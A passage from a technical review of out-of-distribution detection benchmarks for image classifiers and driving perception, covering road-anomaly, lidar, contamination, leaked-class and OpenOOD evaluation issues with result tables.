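Scores did not keep improving with model size. DINOv2's largest version had an OOD score of 83.4, slightly below the second-largest version's 84.8. Training on more varied road data did not help either. Entrants in a second track could also train on other datasets, including Indian and American streets, but the best index there was 62.6. The best PixOOD entries scored almost the same in both tracks (61.2 and 60.8).

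Across all submissions, the semantic and OOD scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05), so a network's accuracy in rain or snow was almost no guide to how well it could detect a strange object.

### OoDIS: one object at a time

Cars may also need to distinguish one animal from several, since each can move separately. RWTH Aachen's OoDIS tests this on 787 images. Its labels split the 262 connected regions in RoadAnomaly21 into 739 objects, partly because of flocks of sheep. A predicted object counts as correct only if its IoU with a true one reaches a threshold, and the final AP averages the results at ten thresholds from 50% to 95%.

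UGainS was the best of the three methods tested in 2024, with a mean AP of 25.2%. Mask2Anomaly had 13.7%, and U3HS, which uses no auxiliary OOD data, had 0.2%. UGainS takes RbA's anomaly scores, picks points in the suspicious regions and uses the segmentation model SAM to outline an object around each point.

UGainS reached only 11.4% on RoadAnomaly21, although RbA's pixel-level AP on those images is above 90%. Good pixel scores therefore don't reliably predict performance on this task. Scores have since improved, at least on RoadObstacle21, where UGainS had 27.2% in 2024 and SAFe reports 41.7% in 2026.

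Small objects were the hardest. For those under 1,000 pixels, UGainS had an AP of 8.5% and Mask2Anomaly 1.3%. For objects over 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly did better, with 32.2% against 17.4% for UGainS. Distant objects look small, so the methods did worst on the objects for which an early warning would be most useful.

### STU: from cameras to lidar

Many self-driving cars also carry a lidar, which returns a cloud of points instead of an image. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether anomaly detectors developed for cameras work on such data. They mounted a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras on a vehicle and recorded 70 sequences with anomalies, 51 of which form a closed test set.

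Two sequences show objects that the team came across in traffic, such as a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, one person placed objects on a quiet road. The team checked that none of the objects occurred in the training data.

The baselines all used the same lidar segmentation network, Mask4Former-3D, so differences between them come mainly from the detection method. The last column repeats the camera results on RoadAnomaly21.

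| Method | Lidar AP | Lidar FPR95 | Camera AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.17 | 58.1 | 17.7 |
| Void classifier | 3.92 | 78.6 | 36.8 |
| Maximum logit | 0.95 | 81.5 | – |
| RbA | 0.81 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11 | 82.4 | 28.9 |

RbA, the best of these methods on camera images, came fourth of five on lidar. Its FPR95 of 100% means it could catch 95% of the anomalous points only by also flagging essentially every normal point. The ensemble, the worst on camera images, came first on lidar.

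These AP values are low partly because anomalies are rare. Only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan are anomalous, so random scores would get an AP well under 0.1%. But the networks also made confident mistakes, such as labelling a chair on the road as a vehicle. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that the ensemble did better because its networks, though individually confident, disagreed with one another.

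RbA's idea may still work for lidar. Nekrasov and colleagues tested it without the original method's changes to the network's decoder, and they describe all five methods as simple baselines. Later work has begun to design detectors for lidar, including *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Both test on STU and on SemanticKITTI, an older lidar dataset, where they treat leftover categories such as "other object" as OOD.

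STU's scores cover only points within 50 metres of the vehicle because the networks train on SemanticKITTI, which has no labels beyond that distance. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 50 metres in about 1.4 seconds. STU's anomaly labels extend to 150 metres, so a later version could test longer distances.

### What a score can certify

Chan and colleagues write that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" and worry that readers will mistake a score for a safety guarantee. They say that their datasets are far too small to represent every type of anomaly, that the obstacle images are heavily biased towards Europe, and that certification would require at least a larger dataset.

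Benchmark organisers defend a narrower use. A shared score lets researchers compare methods that earlier papers had tested on simpler data, and helps them develop better ones. The breakdowns by object size, type and road surface help a developer find a method's weaknesses. The BRAVO organisers have a more ambitious long-term aim of demonstrating statistically that driving systems are robust, but they too call the best score in 2024 far from perfect.

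The current data fall far short of such a demonstration. If a detector found all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, and if those obstacles were independent random samples of what cars meet, the result would only rule out a miss rate above about 0.8% with 95% confidence. That bound is too optimistic, because the obstacles come from only eight scenes and the organisers chose most of the objects.

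## Test sets for image classifiers and their errors

Most researchers who test OOD detectors for image classifiers reuse public datasets, as the 2016 softmax baseline did, rather than collect new images. This costs much less than photographing and labelling road scenes, but most of these datasets were made for other purposes.

Zhang and colleagues charted the settings in the 100-odd papers they surveyed. Each paper is a box, each column in the box stands for an ID dataset, and coloured blocks show which OOD datasets the paper tested against it. The boxes have no consistent pattern, which shows that the papers did not share a common test. Multiple boxes contain hatching, which marks OOD data that Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic or faulty. They add that the inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD came out in 2022.

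### Overlapping names for similar tasks

Part of the disorder comes from terminology. In open-set recognition, a classifier must label images of known classes correctly and reject images of unknown ones, which is essentially the goal of OOD detection. Yet researchers in the two fields develop and compare their methods separately, on different benchmarks. Papers on open-set recognition often split a single dataset, for example by treating six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. Because all the images come from the same source, a detector can't exploit differences in image quality. However, a test with six known classes is a poor guide to how a classifier with 1,000 classes will perform.

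Anomaly detection overlaps less with the other two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the search for inputs that differ strongly from other data points. Such an input may be a rare case from the training distribution, such as a dog, a familiar class, photographed from directly below. Some anomaly researchers also want detectors to flag blurred or damaged images of known classes, but a full-spectrum OOD test would count flagging them as an error.

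### Testing on an unfamiliar source

If researchers fit a detector to the OOD source they test it on, the result may overstate what it can do. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets. For example, a researcher might choose the threshold that best separates CIFAR-10 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then test the detector on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. The test data is half ID and half OOD, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

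Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets and random noise to compare the ordinary two-dataset evaluation, averaged over 46 pairs, with OD-test, averaged over 308 triplets. The clearest failure was a network trained directly to tell the ID dataset from one OOD dataset. It was almost perfect on those two sources, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from a third. In general, the ordinary evaluation overstated accuracy more for methods with more freedom to adapt to the OOD examples.

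ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was still below 80%. A more accurate classifier didn't necessarily make a better detector. The softmax baseline and ODIN both did better on average with VGG, an older network design, than with the more accurate ResNet.

These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC values because they also depend on how well a threshold chosen with one OOD dataset works on another. OD-test is therefore closer to practical use than a test that ignores thresholds.

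### No detector wins on every pair

Researchers can reach different conclusions by choosing different datasets, even if they fit nothing to OOD data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn and paired these with seven OOD datasets. They excluded pairs with many shared classes, leaving 16. All the detectors used fixed settings, with no tuning on OOD data. The table shows AUROC in per cent for six of the pairs.

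| ID data | OOD data | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | **89.7** |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 74.3 | 67.6 | **76.0** |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 95.0 | **95.7** | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 80.7 | 81.2 | **88.1** |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4 | **79.8** | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | **78.5** | 75.3 |

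(STL-10 consists of larger photographs of animals and vehicles, which Tajwar and colleagues shrank to the size of CIFAR images.) Testing only on the first, second and fourth rows could make the Mahalanobis distance look like a clear advance, but testing the same code on the other three would favour ODIN.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the amount of training data. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training set, but on only three when Tajwar and colleagues kept a tenth of the training images. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well. This matters in fields such as medicine, where researchers may have few images and cannot easily tell whether they have enough.

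Tajwar and colleagues also constructed two small examples to show that the inconsistency does not come only from implementation details. In one, two known classes form clusters on a plane, and the unknown points lie in line with them, far beyond the second cluster. A linear classifier becomes more confident farther from the boundary between the classes, so it is more confident about the unknown points than about any known one. The softmax score gets an AUROC of 0%, and the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%.

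In the other example, the unknown points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray members of a known class. Softmax gets 100% because confidence is low near the boundary. The distance score gets 32.5% because the unknown points have close neighbours in the training data, while many known points lie far apart. No fixed rule of either type can be best for both arrangements. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the OOD problem is too broad and that researchers should look for narrower settings where methods perform consistently.

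### Traces of resizing

Six of the 16 pairs have a different problem. They use versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, a dataset of scenes, that Liang and colleagues shrank to 32 × 32 pixels for the ODIN paper. Zhang and colleagues exclude these versions from OpenOOD because obvious resizing artefacts make the images trivial to detect, a finding they credit to a 2020 paper by Tack and others.

Shrinking a large photograph can leave jagged edges and false patterns if the program keeps isolated pixels instead of averaging neighbouring ones. CIFAR images don't have these traces, so a detector could flag a shrunken bedroom because of its rough edges even if it can't recognise that bedrooms are not among its classes. Blum and colleagues found a similar problem in Fishyscapes, where density methods had apparently responded to signs that objects had been pasted into the images.

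The artefacts may have affected the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on all six pairs that use the shrunken images, but on only six of the other ten. The artefacts may not be the cause, since LSUN and TinyImageNet also differ from the other datasets in content. The main conclusion, that no method wins consistently, also holds on the other ten pairs.

Zhang and colleagues point out that PyTorch-OOD, another public library for testing detectors, still included the images in 2023, after the warning.

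### Known objects in the OOD images

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to find a photograph without any of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked how often images in the common OOD test sets for ImageNet contain objects from these classes. Following the usual assumption in this field, they counted an image as OOD only if no such object appeared anywhere in it, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each set and ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

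| OOD test set | Contents | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes from ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes from ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | Classes from ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Classes from ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes from the 2010 ImageNet contest | 26.9% |
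| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images chosen to be difficult | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs filtered by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of 400, the larger percentages are uncertain by about five points either way, which is small compared with the differences between the sets.

Bitterwolf and colleagues call contamination *categorical* if the class itself overlaps with a known one, and *incidental* if the class is new but a particular image happens to contain a known object. The hayfields and cornfields in the Places set are categorical contamination, for example, because ImageNet has classes for hay and corn. A plane in a picture of the sky is incidental. Removing overlapping classes by name does not remove incidental contamination. An earlier group had removed four such classes from Textures,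 including "honeycombed", but 20% of the remaining images still contained known objects, including zebras among the striped patterns.

Many of the sets come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 standard classes. Some of its remaining classes are unsafe to use as unknown ones, because the collection includes both broad and narrow categories, and some overlap without any formal link. Images labelled "police dog", for instance, mostly show German shepherds, which are a standard class.

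A better classifier can score worse when out-of-distribution test images contain objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a Vision Transformer, a stronger classifier, on a picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, so its softmax score was high and the image was accepted as ID, which counted as an error. ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and its rejection of the image counted as correct.

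Contamination also limits the score an ideal detector can reach. If a detector responded only to whether a known object was present and accepted 95% of the images that had one, it would still accept about 54% of Species, and the benchmark would count all of those images as false positives. On SSB-hard, the same detector would get an AUROC of about 79%, because it could not separate the contaminated 41.6% from ordinary ID images. OpenOOD v1.5 uses a version of SSB-hard as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, so a low score there is partly due to label errors.

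To measure how contamination affected results, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples and retested two detectors on the same transformer. On Species, the share of OOD images that the detector accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning therefore widened the Mahalanobis distance's existing lead. Contamination can hide a real difference between methods, but one comparison of two detectors does not show how often it reverses their ranking.

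Bitterwolf and colleagues then assembled a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that contained, even partly, an object from an ImageNet class, along with all ambiguous images. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though that class carries the Latin name of the Bornean species. They accepted the northern elephant seal, which is biologically distinct from ImageNet's "sea lion".

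Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so they displayed a Vision Transformer's five most likely classes next to each image. This might have made them more likely to overlook objects outside those five classes. They acknowledge that the choice of 64 classes is also a matter of judgement, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter.

The NINCO study compared eleven detection methods on its dataset across many networks and found that few consistently improved on softmax. It also tested synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, such as those a broken camera might produce. Many detectors, especially those that did well on natural images, failed to flag these supposedly easy ones, a weakness that a test set of clean photographs would not have revealed.

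### New classes and new-looking images

An OOD dataset usually differs from the ID data in appearance as well as content. Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in subject, but also in colour, background and framing. A high AUROC may therefore come from the semantic shift, the covariate shift, or both. As with resizing artefacts, a detector might succeed by recognising an image's source.

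The choice of test set affects how detection methods rank. Tajwar and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Hsu and others on DomainNet, a collection of images showing the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. Hsu and others tested new classes and new styles separately. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax in most of the tests, and the exception was random noise.

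One remedy is to take the ID and OOD images from the same source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, so they differ mainly in their classes. For ImageNet, a more recent test set, ImageNet-OOD (unrelated to ImageNet-1K-OOD in the table above), is designed to test new classes with as little change in appearance as possible. Li and colleagues cite it as a benchmark that separates semantic from covariate shift more cleanly.

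They used it in their experiments, along with Textures and iNaturalist. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's features, using labelled ID and OOD images. Ordinary detectors don't have labelled OOD examples, so the result estimates the best a feature-based detector could do. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the more difficult OOD sets from ImageNet.

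A network learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and then used dogs as OOD data. The features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A low score can therefore come from a real limit of the detector or its base model, even when the test set is clean.

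The experiments also help explain why results on one OOD set don't carry over to another. For one transformer, Li and colleagues kept only the 32 feature directions that best captured ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but lowered it considerably on Textures and iNaturalist. The useful features differ from set to set, and a developer cannot know which ones will matter without examples of the OOD data.

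### A training class labelled as unknown

The OOD label can also be wrong because of how researchers divide their own data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a case from the Tobacco benchmark, whose classes include memos, forms, résumés and advertisements. Balachandran was testing a detector that switches off random parts of a network and measures how the internal representation of a document changes. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Simpler detectors also did badly, with 55.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 63.4% for nearest neighbours.

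A result so far below 50% means that the detector rated the "unknown" documents as more familiar than the known ones. This was correct here, because the network had trained on memos and the detector had used the same memos to learn what normal documents look like. Whoever defined the split had labelled this training class as OOD because it resembled the other classes and so seemed likely to make a difficult test.

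Balachandran corrected the error in two ways. Replacing memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the AUROC to 93.6% without retraining. Training new networks on data without memos raised the AUROC for memos to 91.1%, averaged over five training runs. The same correction gave AUROCs of 81.8% to 89.1% for three other classes. He trained 35 networks in total, including 15 on newsgroup posts.

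Balachandran traces the faulty split to his own earlier audit, not to the paper that introduced this kind of detector, which had correctly kept its OOD class out of training. The case therefore shows that the mistake can happen, but not how common it is.

### A test for leaked classes

Retraining a network for every suspicious class is expensive, so Balachandran devised a cheaper test. It compares two numbers computed from the network's features:

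- the AUROC of a linear classifier trained with labels to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data
- the better AUROC of two ordinary detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, which see only ID training data

The test flags a leak if the linear classifier reaches at least 95% and the better detector stays below 65%. A network learns to separate its training classes, so a classifier with labels finds a leaked class easily. The ordinary detectors miss it because its examples are part of what they treat as normal. A class that is new but difficult should be hard for both the detectors and the classifier. One newsgroup about Mac hardware fits this description, since the detectors scored 51% to 60% and the linear classifier scored 88.2%.

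To check the test, Balachandran constructed 52 cases from four networks, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Supposed OOD class | Cases | Linear classifier | Better detector | Leaks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training class, included in the detector's ID data | 20 | 96–100% | 25–78% | 18 |
| The same class, removed from the detector's ID data | 20 | 96–100% | 81–100% | 0 |
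| Images from another dataset | 12 | 94–100% | 64–100% | 1 |

The test caught 18 of 20 leaks and correctly passed 31 of 32 clean cases. Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10's cats, one on each type of network. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 70% to 97% for leaks caught and 84% to 99% for clean cases passed. Balachandran also warns that the cases are not independent, since they share four networks.

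The comparison between the first two rows is the most convincing part, since only the detector's ID data differs between them. It also shows a limit of the test, which checks only for leaks into the data that the detector uses. The second row's split passes even though the network had trained on the supposed OOD class, so the class was not OOD under the usual label rule.

The test's thresholds come from the Tobacco case, but it is unreliable even there. With the network's ordinary features, which Balachandran recommends, the test detected the leak in only two of five training runs. The leak was clear in every run only with the features of the detector he was originally testing.

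### An audit of 24 standard pairs

Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD data, made by combining the same four networks with datasets such as SVHN, MNIST and STL-10. The test flagged one leak, for the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The linear classifier reached 95.3% and the better detector 63.5%, both just inside the limits. Balachandran considers this a difficult pair, not a leak. The detectors fitted their model of normal images to CIFAR-100 alone, and CIFAR-10's broad classes resemble many of CIFAR-100's narrower ones. The test did not flag the same pair for the transformer.

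His explanation is sound, but the audit is weaker evidence than it may seem. Twelve of the 24 pairs, including this one, appear to be the same as the "another dataset" cases in his earlier check. The standard pairs also take their OOD images from separate datasets, so none of them could contain this kind of leak. The audit therefore measures the test's false alarm rate on such pairs and doesn't estimate how many published benchmarks have a leak.

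One pair that passed, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, has a labelling problem because the datasets share nine of their ten classes. Tajwar and colleagues excluded the pair for that reason, but Balachandran counts it as clean. If all ten classes are equally common, a detector that responded only to new classes would reach an AUROC of about 55% on this pair, but the better detector reached 77% on one network and 80% on the other. Much of that score must come from differences in how the images look, and the test was not designed to detect this.

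A related index by Ascarate and others (2026) measures, without any training, how mixed the held-out class is with its neighbours. According to Balachandran, they show that scores can collapse or invert when the held-out class lies among the normal examples in the network's features. Balachandran's own version of the index separated the leaked from the clean among his 52 cases with an AUROC of only 52%, against 99.5% for his test. He had built those cases around the leak his test is designed to detect, in which the class forms a separate cluster with few neighbours from other classes. He recommends using both the index and his test to audit a benchmark.

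## OpenOOD: one codebase, fixed splits and a leaderboard

OpenOOD tries to make results for image classifiers comparable by fixing the test sets and running every detector through the same code. Its two main releases, version 1 (2022) and version 1.5 (June 2023), both use public images with public labels.

### Thirty-five methods from four fields

For version 1, Yang and colleagues collected 35 methods that researchers had developed largely in isolation. Four came from anomaly detection, three from open-set recognition and 22 from OOD detection. The other six estimate a model's uncertainty or alter training images. Of the nine benchmarks, one used a factory inspection dataset (MVTec-AD), four split a single dataset into known and unknown classes, and four used a whole dataset as ID data.

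The shared code removed many of the differences that had made earlier papers hard to compare. Every method used the same network on a given dataset, and methods that needed training mostly followed the same 100-epoch schedule. For methods with adjustable settings, Yang and colleagues tried only the five most common values and kept the value with the best AUROC on validation data.

OpenOOD also tested methods outside their original field. DRÆM, a factory inspection method that compares an image with a reconstruction of it, had an AUROC of 97.0% on MVTec-AD. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it reached only 77.3% on similar-looking OOD images, against 86.9% for the softmax baseline. But with CIFAR-100 as ID data and digits, clothing, textures and scenes as OOD data, DRÆM reached 85.4%, and the best post-hoc detector reached 82.4%. DRÆM ignores class labels, so appearance alone is apparently enough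 for a detector to do well when the OOD images look very different from the ID images. PatchCore, the best method on MVTec-AD with 98.0%, took more than 48 hours on each of the other benchmarks and has no results there.

### Problems in version 1

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had run each method only once. Zhang and colleagues later averaged three training runs for every dataset except the full ImageNet, and their results show how unreliable a single run can be. On CIFAR-10's easier OOD sets, the standard deviation of AUROC across runs was 0.4 points for softmax but 15.5 points for OpenGAN, which trains a generative network on the classifier's features.

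Version 1 also relied mostly on small images. Three of its four OOD benchmarks used MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data, and it tested no methods that require training on ImageNet.

A more serious error affected methods that train on auxiliary OOD images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Yang and colleagues used the whole TinyImageNet training set as auxiliary data, although TinyImageNet was also one of the OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues note that the overlap between auxiliary and test classes turned the test into ordinary supervised classification. This should have inflated the scores, yet outlier exposure did worse than softmax on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues note that the auxiliary images were not purely OOD. TinyImageNet shares some classes with CIFAR, so training on it probably lowered the network's confidence on classes it was supposed to recognise.

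In the version 1 table, the energy score's near-OOD AUROC of 71.3% with CIFAR-100 as ID data looks like a mistake in the code or settings. The maximum logit had 81.0%, and the two scores should be similar because the largest logit usually dominates the sum inside the energy formula. In version 1.5 they are 80.9% for energy and 81.1% for the maximum logit. Zhang and colleagues mention fixing implementation bugs but don't say whether one of them caused the earlier gap. An error like this in a shared codebase can spread to every paper that copies its results.

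Version 1 also counted ID images as positive, so its FPR95 and precision-recall values are not comparable with those of version 1.5.

### The ImageNet-1K protocol in version 1.5

The largest benchmark uses the standard 1,000-class ImageNet as ID data. Zhang and colleagues leave its 1.2 million training images unchanged, so anyone can test an existing pretrained classifier. They divide the 50,000 images of the official validation set into 45,000 for testing and 5,000 for choosing a detector's settings.

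The OOD test data consists of five datasets in two groups:

- *Near-OOD* contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its developers checked by hand.
- *Far-OOD* contains iNaturalist (plants), Textures (patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

Another 1,763 images from OpenImage-O form the OOD validation set. This benchmark has no auxiliary OOD training data because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test sets.

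The evaluation computes AUROC separately for each OOD dataset and then averages the scores within each group. NINCO therefore counts as much as SSB-hard, although it has about an eighth as many images.

Zhang and colleagues split the ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well existing detectors did on them, because with 1,000 varied ID classes it is hard to say which new classes are similar in meaning. Their finding that near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD images is therefore true by construction on ImageNet. On CIFAR they split the sets by content, with objects in the near-OOD sets and digits, textures or scenes in the far-OOD sets.

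A 2023 benchmark by Galil and others builds a new series of difficulty levels for each combination of classifier and detector. Zhang and colleagues object that two detectors would then be tested on different images at the same nominal level, and that sorting the images requires processing nearly all of ImageNet-21K.

### The smaller benchmarks

Version 1.5 has three smaller benchmarks for developers who can't afford to train on the full ImageNet.

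| ID data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from TinyImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from TinyImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
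| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 images from the scene dataset Places365 because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. Version 1 had removed 2,502 TinyImageNet images when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. The 1,000 OOD validation images come from 20 TinyImageNet classes that don't appear in the test data.

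ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with the same OOD test sets as the full version, so developers can see how a detector's results change with the number of known classes.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the faulty auxiliary data. For training on the CIFAR benchmarks, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove the 203 related to CIFAR, leaving 597. For ImageNet-200, the auxiliary data comes from ImageNet's other 800 classes.

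### How the new splits changed the ranking

For ImageNet, version 1 counted iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Species and ImageNet-O as near-OOD, and Textures and the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group and dropped Species, ImageNet-O and the digit datasets.

The table shows AUROC on ImageNet for five detectors in both versions, in per cent. The base model was a ResNet-50 each time.

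| Detector | Near-OOD, v1 | Near-OOD, v1.5 | Far-OOD, v1 | Far-OOD, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 69.3 | 76.0 | 86.2 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 73.5 | 75.9 | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 79.3 | 77.4 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 72.1 | 98.4 | 92.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.8 | 71.1 | 98.0 | 90.2 |

(ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.)

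Nearest neighbours had the best near-OOD result of all post-hoc detectors in version 1, 11.5 points above softmax, but was 4.9 points below softmax in version 1.5. The most likely cause is the change in test images, though some settings may also have changed. ImageNet-O contains images chosen to fool a ResNet-50 with the softmax score, which put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage in version 1. Species had a different fault, as its images contained many known objects.

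A paper that cites "OpenOOD near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet" could therefore mean either of two quite different quantities.

### From a pretrained model to a leaderboard entry

The software includes an *evaluator*, which runs the whole test in a few lines of Python. For ASH, the activation-shaping method, on ImageNet-1K, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer loads a ResNet-50 with fixed, publicly available weights. This classifier has an accuracy of 76.18% on ImageNet.
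2. The developer passes the evaluator the network, the name of the ID dataset, the image preprocessing that belongs to the weights, and the name of the detector.
3. The evaluator downloads the test images and prepares the detector. Nearest neighbours would need the features of ImageNet's training images at this stage.
4. If the developer turns on the automatic search, the evaluator tries a list of settings on the ID and OOD validation images and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. The search is off by default.
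5. The evaluator computes a detection score for each test image, compares the ID images with each OOD dataset in turn, and reports AUROC, the precision-recall area and FPR95.
6. To enter the leaderboard, the developer opens an issue on the project's GitHub page and supplies the results.

The weights in step 1 need to stay fixed because newer weights can change the scores even when the architecture is the same. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) reports that later weights from the same library classify ImageNet more accurately but are much worse for OOD detection.

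*CombOOD results for OpenOOD Leadboard* (rmagesh148, 2024) is a typical submission. It is a May 2024 request to add CombOOD, a post-hoc detector, to the leaderboard, with a link to the results. A maintainer requested files in a standard format, then noticed that the results came from the version 1 test sets, which still included MNIST as OOD data for ImageNet. He asked the developers to rerun their method on ImageNet and both CIFAR benchmarks. One of them asked where to download ImageNet-200 and which values to use for normalising the images. The maintainer explained that ImageNet-200 is a subset of the full dataset and pointed to the normalisation values in the code.

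This exchange shows that the maintainers check entries, at least for obvious mismatches. But the developers submitted numbers they had computed themselves, so the maintainers could not have known whether someone had tuned a detector on the test images.

| | Fishyscapes | SegmentMeIfYouCan | OpenOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs a new detector | Organisers | Participants | Participants |
| Who computes its scores | Organisers | Organisers | Participants |
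| Test images | Hidden, except for their sources | Public | Public |
| Test labels | Hidden | Private | Public |
| Base model | Any | Any | Fixed ResNets in the main comparison |

Public labels make overfitting easier, but they also let outsiders find labelling errors, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for several of the test sets. OpenOOD's fixed networks are a separate advantage over the road benchmarks.

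### No detector wins everywhere

Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods themselves, 20 of them post-hoc. The table shows AUROC in per cent for nine post-hoc detectors. Within each benchmark, all nine use the same trained networks, so the differences in AUROC come from how each detector computes its score. Bold marks the highest value in each column.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
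|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | **83.7** | 90.8 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
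| ViM | 88.7 | **93.5** | 78.7 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | **90.6** | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | **93.9** | **78.2** | **95.7** |

A post-hoc detector's near-OOD rank on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicts its rank on ImageNet-1K. Over the 19 detectors with results on both, the rank correlation is 0.28. Nearest neighbours ranks first of 20 detectors on CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K, while ASH ranks 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K.

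ImageNet-200 is a much better stand-in for ImageNet-1K. The same detectors' rankings on the two datasets have a correlation of 0.83, even though the ImageNet-200 results come from a smaller network. Network depth alone can't explain ASH's poor results on CIFAR-10, because ASH does well on ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18, which has the same nominal depth. The size and variety of the images may matter more.

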